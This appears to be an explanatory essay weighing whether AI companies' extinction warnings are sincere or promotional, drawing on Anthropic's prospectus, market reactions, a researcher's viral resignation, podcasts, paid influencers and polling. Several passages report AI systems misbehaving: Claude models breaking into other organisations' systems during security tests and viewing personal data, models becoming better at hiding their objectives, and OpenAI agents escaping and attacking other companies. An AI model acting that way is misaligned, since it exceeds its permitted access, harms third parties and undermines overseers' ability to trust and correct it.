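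Other passages are more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also said its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure their alignment, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

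*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the disclosure that four Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One found a password, took administrator access and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Anthropic also presented its safety mission as a reason to invest. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic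 investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

Recursive self-improvement can support both readings. Anthropic warned investors that AI that helps build better AI might advance faster than the company could test new models. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that this process is central to the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On the day the shares began trading, the campaigner Max Tegmark accused the company's leaders of warning about self-improvement in public while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

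Mowshowitz mainly complains that Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus. The document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and makes the company seem less willing to pay for safety than he believes it is. Anthropic also told investors that it would let in independent evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. An investor worried about costs could find that reassuring.

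Mowshowitz's observation is fairly weak evidence against the simplest version of the advertising theory. If talk of extinction attracted capital, we would expect a prospectus to contain plenty of it, but lawyers write these documents cautiously, and every investor had already heard Amodei's stronger warnings that September.

### Why a prospectus has to mention extinction

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them. If it leaves out something important, buyers who lose money can sue, usually without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

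Anthropic would probably have had to mention extinction whatever its managers believed, because Hubinger had publicly put the risk above 10% and a shareholder could later have cited his post in court. The mention is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or promotion.

The length of the section isn't much better as evidence. Mills reports that Anthropic's list of risks ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But the next longest list in her comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and few people think those threaten human survival. AI risks are also common in company reports now. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed at least one in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Most of them were concerned about hacking or damage to their reputations.

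The State of AI, an online publication, sees more significance in the filing. It argues that discussing existential risk used to have unusually few downsides for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors, whereas a company is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus. That does distinguish the filing from an interview or an essay, but shareholders sue over risks that a company hid and have little reason to sue over one that it exaggerated. The statement about the four models is better evidence than the sentence about extinction because it describes particular events, and Anthropic could get into serious trouble for describing them falsely.

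A few of the disclosures describe how warning people about AI could hurt the company. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). It also listed "political backlash" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so these risks were real. They make it harder to argue that warnings are free publicity, although a company might accept some lawsuits for the sake of a good reputation with customers.

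Chakravorti himself objects that a prospectus covers only the harm AI could do to shareholders. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mocked the same limitation before the filing, with a fake risk factor in which management considers the collapse of civilisation acceptable in pursuit of its noble mission.

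### How analysts and buyers reacted

Professional analysts mostly described the danger in ordinary business terms. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more access to real systems. He expects it to hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower launches or lost trust. His analysis applies whether or not AI could cause human extinction.

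Before the filing, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's safety mission as a question of governance, asking whether the founders would keep control and whether the trust would survive. It gave Anthropic 8.0 and said the prospectus could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. That wide range implies that the mission could hurt shareholders as well as help them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggested that ordinary shareholders would find the promise and the danger unusually hard to weigh.

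Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. *Fortune* reported that the price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

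We can't infer much from the first-day rise. Banks usually price new shares a little low, and Ritter's records show an average first-day gain of nearly 20% on American offerings since 1980, so Anthropic's was ordinary. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The later recovery included 30 November, when Amodei announced a delay to the next model, so the delay can't have hurt the shares badly, but we can't tell whether it helped or hurt them overall.

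Sales growth accounts for a little over half of the increase in Anthropic's value between an earlier private funding round and the close of its first day of trading. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates that the private round, at $965 billion, valued the company at 20.5 times the annual revenue it reported in May. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. At 20.5 times that, the company would have been worth $1.38 trillion, but at the first day's closing price it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The rest of the increase might come from the warnings, better models, a rising market or the fact that people can sell listed shares whenever they like.

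Anthropic ended its first day worth less than $2 trillion, but that doesn't show that warnings put investors off. On 6 September, just before Coxon resigned, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of ending its first day worth at least $2 trillion, which left a 40% chance that it would fall short. Mowshowitz also describes a rough quarter in which Anthropic's growth slowed and OpenAI's Astra impressed customers, which could explain the shortfall.

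### The morning of 14 September

Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September 2026, so investors who wanted to act on the warnings had to trade other companies. Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and markets opened on Monday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded these changes by late that morning:

| Shares | Change | Connection to AI |
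|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Marvell | −5% to −6% | Make chips |
| Nvidia | more than −3% | Makes the leading AI chips |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Builds data centres |
| Meta | +1.4% | Builds data centres and models |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Builds data centres |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Builds data centres, owns Google DeepMind |

Chipmakers' shares fell, as the cost reading predicts, but Alphabet's rose even though the head of its AI laboratory had just agreed to slow down. Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained that if AI stops improving so quickly, the companies that buy chips can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have. Chipmakers would then lose orders.

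On this account, investors were reacting to the proposed slowdown and need not have believed the warnings about extinction. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no company had announced a halt to training. Dan Ives, a prominent technology analyst, told investors that Meta and software companies could use any pause to catch up. Both men have financial interests that could bias their views. Luria's firm earns money when people trade shares, and in 2025 Ives lent his name to a fund that invests in AI companies.

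CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* connects the fall to the executives in its headline, but other pressures on the market that morning could have caused some of it. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel because of attacks in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. Even the split between chipmakers and their customers isn't conclusive, because higher interest rates may do less harm to companies with large, steady profits, such as Microsoft and Alphabet.

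Chip shares had also fallen sharply before without a warning about AI risk. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) describes a day in June when the chipmaker Micron lost 13.2% and the Nasdaq 100 index lost 3.3%, after a sell-off in South Korea.

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news on a share price from other influences. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from its actual move on the day. Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually fall 2% when the market falls 1%. If they fall 6% on such a day, the "abnormal return" is −4%, the part that the market's fall doesn't explain. A good study would repeat this for many warnings and leave out days with other big news. Nobody seems to have published one for the warnings of September 2026, and a single Monday with an oil shock would be a poor basis for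 one.

### Rivals and investors with something at stake

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the most prominent opponent of the warnings within the industry. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and claimed Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denies saying anything like that. In January 2026 Huang complained that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March, also reports his view that Americans' lower trust in AI is helping China win on innovation.

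If Huang is right that the warnings drive investors away, they are poor advertising. His chip sales give him a reason to dislike the warnings, but he also has an interest in the success of Anthropic, which issues them, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

Altman has been less consistent about Anthropic. He mocked its burning-house advertisement, but in September he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. He told *Fortune* that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI much further, and that AI beyond human control was "absolutely" possible. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers and was preparing his own share sale, so mocking its advertising suited him commercially. His agreement in September is somewhat better evidence of what he thinks, because it partly endorsed a rival's argument. By then, though, OpenAI's agents had attacked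 other companies, and calling the danger invented would have been awkward for him.

The two companies' tone just before those warnings doesn't fit a simple marketing plan. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted on 2 September that Anthropic, which was closer to selling shares, sounded more commercial. It advertised 85% fewer interruptions from its safeguards on medical and biological questions, while OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work. A company that expected fear to raise its share price would probably have sounded more cautious as it got closer to selling shares. But within two weeks, Amodei was warning about AI agents seizing the internet.

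In June, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising AI hype, had already called both companies' talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. He thought it was meant to soothe a public that had turned against AI, whereas the usual charge is that the companies want to frighten people. Marcus doesn't run a competing laboratory, but he has built much of his public reputation on doubting the AI industry.

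David Sacks, a technology investor who had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, wanted the share sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. These positions are consistent, because a company misleads investors whether it exaggerates a danger or hides it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has no shares to promote but has long campaigned for stricter financial rules, also asked for more scrutiny before the risks reached ordinary people's savings.

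### What executives say when somebody asks them

The best-known survey of executives on this subject polled 119 people at the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* reports that 42% of them thought AI could "destroy humanity" in five to ten years.

That is about 50 people, who had chosen to attend one conference and don't represent chief executives in general. They answered two weeks after the heads of the AI companies signed the statement on extinction. The word "could" covers everything from a one-in-a-million chance to a likely outcome, so the poll doesn't show how probable they thought it was. It does show that many business leaders were willing to take the idea seriously in the summer of 2023, though their views may have changed since.

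More recent surveys mostly concern money. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey of fund managers, 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage to markets. KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed 204 American executives in May 2026, and only 26% said they could fully see how much it cost them to run AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that customers were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, which the investor considered a risk worth watching.

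These surveys covered costs and markets. They show what worries executives and fund managers at work, but they can't show whether the same people believe the warnings about extinction. A fund manager can protect clients from a bubble by selling shares, but has no comparable way to protect them from extinction.

AI chiefs seem to have taken the risk of frightening people seriously. In March 2026, several told Axios privately that they were nervous about a public backlash strong enough to produce a movement to ban AI before the 2028 presidential election. They disagreed about how to offer a more hopeful message. Most of the public remarks in that report concerned lost jobs and social disruption, so the chiefs may have been less worried about the effect of talking about extinction.

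The people Axios asked to explain the bleak talk disagreed about the motive. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed it to fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives were expressing genuine concern, but his firm advises chief executives, which gives him a reason to speak well of them.

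By the autumn, Anthropic was discussing the backlash with investors. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, took questions from possible shareholders before the prospectus came out, and that the company planned to list public hostility to AI as a key risk. Apart from the legal requirement to do so, an executive who thought fear was good for business would have had little reason to list it.

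## How do podcasts and social media shape opinion on AI risk?

Many people now hear warnings about AI from podcasts or from strangers on social media. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 32% of American adults got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. About a fifth of adults, and more than a third of those under 30, regularly got news from influencers, people with large online followings who post about current events. In the Reuters Institute's survey from early 2025, 54% of Americans had got news from social media or video sites in the past week, slightly more than had got it from television.

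### From a two-hour interview to one sentence

A warning often starts in a long interview. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, talked for two hours in The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). Two weeks later he recorded another long conversation for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl observed that people who regularly watch a performer come to feel they know him, even though he has never heard of them. A podcast guest can benefit from a similar effect. Listeners hear him hesitate, joke and answer objections, which gives them much more to judge him by than a newspaper quotation does, although a fluent speaker can seem honest throughout a long interview and still be wrong.

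The host matters too. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued in 1955 that ideas often spread from the media to a few people whom others trust, and from them to everyone else. A host with a loyal following is one of those trusted people, so listeners who know nothing about AI may take a guest seriously if the host does.

Far more people see a title or a short clip than hear the whole interview, and claims can change when they are repeated. The title of Kokotajlo's July interview gives AI a 70% chance of going "horribly wrong". The show's description changes this to a 70% chance of human extinction, a much narrower claim, because a permanent dictatorship would also count as going horribly wrong.

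Social media companies rank posts largely by how likely users are to react to them, which favours strong emotion. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) studied nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that readers were more likely to email those that provoked awe, anger or anxiety. William Brady and colleagues (2017) found that each extra moral-emotional word in a tweet about a political controversy was associated with about 20% more reposts. Predictions of extinction and angry posts calling those predictions a con both suit this system.

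A long interview can also reach people in power. In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over by 2030 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat 2025). That month the American vice-president, JD Vance, told Douthat on the same *New York Times* podcast that he had read the scenario. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the scenario's web page in its first few weeks, and video versions got millions of views.

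### Coxon's seven posts

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the posts at length. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought Anthropic understood this but kept going because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

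Coxon's accusation was narrower than many people assumed. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he feared that the race would force Anthropic to cut corners, but that he had not seen it compromise on safety to beat its competitors. If he had been inventing a scandal, he would probably have claimed to have seen this.

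Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about four months and left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still owned OpenAI shares, so he could profit from excitement about AI in general, though he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness too.

Within hours Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The 10% figure alone leaves out his clarification, which the Daily Wire also quotes, that he considers the risk from present models low and is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

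Other insiders supported Coxon. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the situation called for "extreme caution". On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's candour convinced some people that he was sincere but didn't make them think better of his employer.

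Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's first post on 9 September. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave 142 million after about a day and a half, and paddo gave 169 million on 13 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, including repeat views by the same user.

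View counts do not measure belief either, because they include people who were terrified, laughed or scrolled past. By 13 September there was about one like for every 214 views, and people like posts for many reasons.

### Why Coxon and not Leike or Sharma?

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and reached far fewer people. The view counts for Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma come from Lichtenberg.

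| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Job | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Trained models at Anthropic |
| Main message | OpenAI puts products before safety | The world is in peril, and not only from AI | AI companies are risking everyone's lives |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | 142 million in about a day and a half |

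Coxon was the most junior of the three, so seniority doesn't explain the difference, but his wording may explain some of it. In a letter quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, Sharma wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and of wisdom failing to keep up with power. Leike wrote about one company's priorities. Coxon wrote that AI might kill everyone within a few years, which is easier to understand and repeat. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the post spread partly because "fear sells". But Hinton and others had already said much the same thing without this reaction.

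paddo argues that the replies made the difference, because earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies. The timing fits. Coxon posted soon after 8 p.m. in New York, and Hubinger had answered by the time Stanciuc's article came out about seven hours later, so his reply was visible for most of the period when the post was spreading. But paddo is wrong about the silence. In 2024 Altman publicly replied to Leike that he was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Altman's agreement didn't bring Leike 100 million views, though he didn't say that AI might kill everyone or put a number on it.

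The public may also have been more receptive by September. OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies in July, and Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had become angry about data centres, which majorities opposed for the first time in February and March 2026. Sharma's post doesn't fit this explanation well, because it appeared just as opinion was turning but got about a sixth as many views as Leike's, which came out before data centres were much of an issue. Perhaps a warning also has to be easy to sum up in a sentence, even when the public is angry.

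It could also have been luck. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had about 14,000 people choose from 48 unknown songs. Some participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely failed completely, but nobody could have predicted which would come first. If posts on X spread in the same way, a few early reposts may have mattered more than what Coxon wrote.

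Lichtenberg describes a related idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true or false claims, so Coxon's enormous reach doesn't make him more credible than Sharma. The three posts differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed.

### Was it planned?

The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. According to The Daily Wire, staff at three groups that campaign on AI policy shared his first post within 15 minutes, although his account had been almost inactive before. The groups or their affiliates had received about $5 million in total from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, on the advice of a fund that supports work on existential risk. The Daily Wire concluded that the resignation was an "op".

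Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with any third party. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a summary copied to an online forum, adds that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews at the same time. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, and its founder also works for a venture capital firm. But if DEY. was already helping Coxon when he spoke to Fox, his denial was false, and listeners would have good reason to trust him less.

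Lambert calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to spread the word, which is normal for someone resigning with a message. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made the episode look more organised. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but still thinks Coxon is genuine, so his judgment is more useful evidence of Coxon's sincerity than that of people who share Coxon's fears.

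So there was some planning, but it is poor evidence that Coxon didn't believe what he wrote, because a person who thinks everyone may die has good reason to want a skilled publicist. The connections also lead to safety campaigners, who have wanted stricter rules for years, not to Anthropic's managers. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is the only link to the company in the funding the Daily Wire traced, and he was paying for work on existential risk long before Anthropic existed.

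### What happened in Congress

By the afternoon of 9 September, politicians from both parties had responded to the post. Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. The Daily Wire cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who answered the post by calling for regulation, all but three of them Democrats.

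Coxon's post gave a much larger audience to some politicians who already wanted restrictions on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to ban superintelligence, but he had announced that plan on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu renewed an existing proposal for an AI "kill switch".

There is better evidence that Coxon's resignation influenced a bill by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. People familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that it was a large part of the motivation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semafor contrasts the bill with stricter plans from Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted a new federal agency and criminal penalties for companies. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators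 on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

OpenAI's escaped agents had already alarmed Washington, and elections were two months away. A politician who sees that a post has 100 million views can also reasonably guess that voters care about the issue, whether or not they believe the post. A viral warning may therefore change policy before it changes public opinion.

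### Who hosts whom

The 80,000 Hours Podcast regularly gives worried researchers several hours to explain their concerns. It belongs to a nonprofit that helps people find careers reducing risks from AI, so its stance is clear. Professional journalists make the series The Last Invention. Its episode *The AI Doomers* let Soares and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety startup, make their best case for stopping superintelligence.

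Investors have their own podcasts. David Sacks, who blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is one of the four investors who host *All-In*. Andreessen's firm also has a podcast, which he used to promote his argument that AI will save the world. Listeners hear from people who know the industry well and would lose money if fear of AI led to strict regulation.

Ed Zitron's podcast *Better Offline* is hostile to the AI companies because he thinks they exaggerate what AI can do. He sees warnings about superintelligence as part of the sales pitch. Influence's *Ed Zitron* (2025) quotes his prediction that AI will be the technology industry's equivalent of sub-prime mortgages, the bad loans behind the 2008 financial crisis. Investors who call the warnings fearmongering, by contrast, usually think AI is powerful and good.

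The largest podcasts host a wide range of guests. Joe Rogan had 14.5 million followers on Spotify in 2024, and the Reuters Institute found that 22% of Americans had come across his news or commentary in one week of January 2025. His guests have included Andreessen and Jensen Huang as well as Kokotajlo. In June 2025 he was appalled to learn that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *The Diary of a CEO*, which passed 10 million YouTube subscribers in 2025, has given a lot of time to researchers who worry about AI, but its host, Steven Bartlett, mostly interviews people about business and health.

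These figures don't show that any one view dominates. Rogan's followers came for comedy, sport and hundreds of other subjects, and may have skipped the episodes about AI. Most shows also publish only favorable audience numbers. A fair comparison would take a large sample of episodes about AI, record what each host and guest said about the danger, and weight each episode by its audience size. Coxon's post shows that a worried message can get an enormous burst of attention, but not that people hear such messages most of the time.

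### Paid messages

Some of what people see online is advertising that looks like opinion. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. It found at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Most of the articles defended the industry, argued against regulation or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and some attacked "doomers". Only three were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures.

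The investigation relies on the links in the posts. Clicking one usually sent the browser through a tracking address before the article opened. The same address appears in other campaigns by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up, and many of the final links included the company's name as the source of the visit. This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't usually show who the client was. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman of OpenAI and to Andreessen. Other campaigns had links to a group associated with Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment.

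Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible behaviour by AI companies, so it had more reason to look for industry money. But it published its data, so anyone can check the links.

Safety groups also pay for publicity. In 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored a video on the science channel SciShow, which disclosed the sponsorship to viewers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has a programme that funds online creators who cover AI. The Center for AI Safety announced plans for emotional video advertisements, podcasts and "strategic influencer collaborations", although the announcement doesn't show whom it paid or how much.

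Creators who are paid for a post may still believe everything they say in it, and many safety-funded creators probably do. But viewers can't take a payment into account if they don't know about it, so disclosure matters more than which side is paying. Most of the posts that Model Republic found disclosed payment poorly or not at all.

### Do listeners change their minds?

People choose which podcasts to hear, so a survey that found more fear among Kokotajlo's listeners wouldn't show that he had frightened them. They may have listened because they were already worried. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see or hear.

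In 2024 Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues encouraged randomly chosen young Americans to follow left-leaning online creators for five months, and the participants' policy views moved to the left. Creators who rarely talked about politics were at least as persuasive per video as those who talked about it constantly, perhaps because followers felt close to them and weren't expecting an argument. This suggests that a remark about AI from a cooking or fitness channel could influence opinion more than another episode of a show about AI.

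The evidence on whether feed ranking changes political opinions is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, and their political attitudes barely changed. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the ranked feed made people's opinions somewhat more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. People had followed new accounts because of the ranking, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If ranking affects who people follow on AI in the same way, someone who followed Soares or Sacks in September 2026 may still be hearing from him long after Coxon's post disappeared from view.

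For AI, the closest thing to a podcast study is Kestin and Soares's study of a Harvard event, which left a self-selected audience somewhat more worried. Researchers could test this better by paying ordinary people to listen to Kokotajlo, Andreessen or an unrelated programme, then asking them a month later how dangerous they think AI is.

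## How worried are the public and AI researchers?

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Three years later, after open letters and resignations over AI risk, the figure was 45%.

These polls measure how many people already believe something like the warnings, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. They don't show whether people trust those who give the warnings, because a person can fear AI and still think that Altman's warnings are advertising.

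### The same question for three years

Most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single moment, so comparable data from year to year is rare, according to Our World in Data. But YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The 2023 figures below come from YouGov and YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, and the later ones from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). A dash means the source gives no figure.

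| Date | Americans surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

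The margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points for a poll of about 1,100 people, and nearly 6 for the difference between two such polls. The rise from 36% in late 2024 to 43% in June 2025 is therefore probably real. The difference between 46% and 45% is too small to be meaningful. Concern was lowest in the winter after Altman and Amodei had started to sound more optimistic. That may be a coincidence, because by then people had also had two years to get used to ChatGPT.

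All of these polls came before Coxon's resignation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (from 45% to 44%). Roughly a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal. If moderates didn't change their minds, the 19-point rise among liberals would lift the national figure by about 5 points, to around 50%.

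Answers to a broader question have been similarly stable. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In Pew's older surveys, the concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The big change in American opinion therefore came in the months after ChatGPT's release. The pause letter and the extinction statement also appeared in those months, so the effect of the product can't be separated from the effect of the warnings.

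### Concerned, likely or possible

Other polls have given much higher and much lower numbers than YouGov's series.

| Subject of the question | Answer | Date and sample |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends the human race | 46% concerned, 44% think it at least somewhat likely, 10% think it impossible | 7–11 April 2023, 1,000 adult citizens |
| AI destroys humanity | 53% think it likely | October 2025, US adults |
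| Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters |
| AI surpasses human intelligence | 88% more concerned than excited | 16–17 September 2026, 1,206 adults |
| The speed of AI development | 64% think it too fast | October 2026, US adults |

Yahoo and YouGov ran the October 2025 poll. The online magazine The Argument ran the poll of registered voters, which Jain (2026) presents in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. CNN and the polling company SSRS ran the September poll, according to 김 (2026) in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran the October poll, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) adds that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own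 to harm people, and want to slow development rather than stop it.

The word "concerned" mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. Someone who thought a plane had a 5% chance of crashing would be very concerned about boarding it, but wouldn't say it was likely to crash. YouGov's question also doesn't specify whether people should rate the outcome itself or their worry given the odds. People can also think something is likely without being concerned about it. In April 2023, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

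People can call an outcome possible even if they think it very unlikely. Only 10% in that poll said it was impossible for AI to end the human race, so a pollster who wanted an alarming headline could have written that 90% of Americans wouldn't rule it out.

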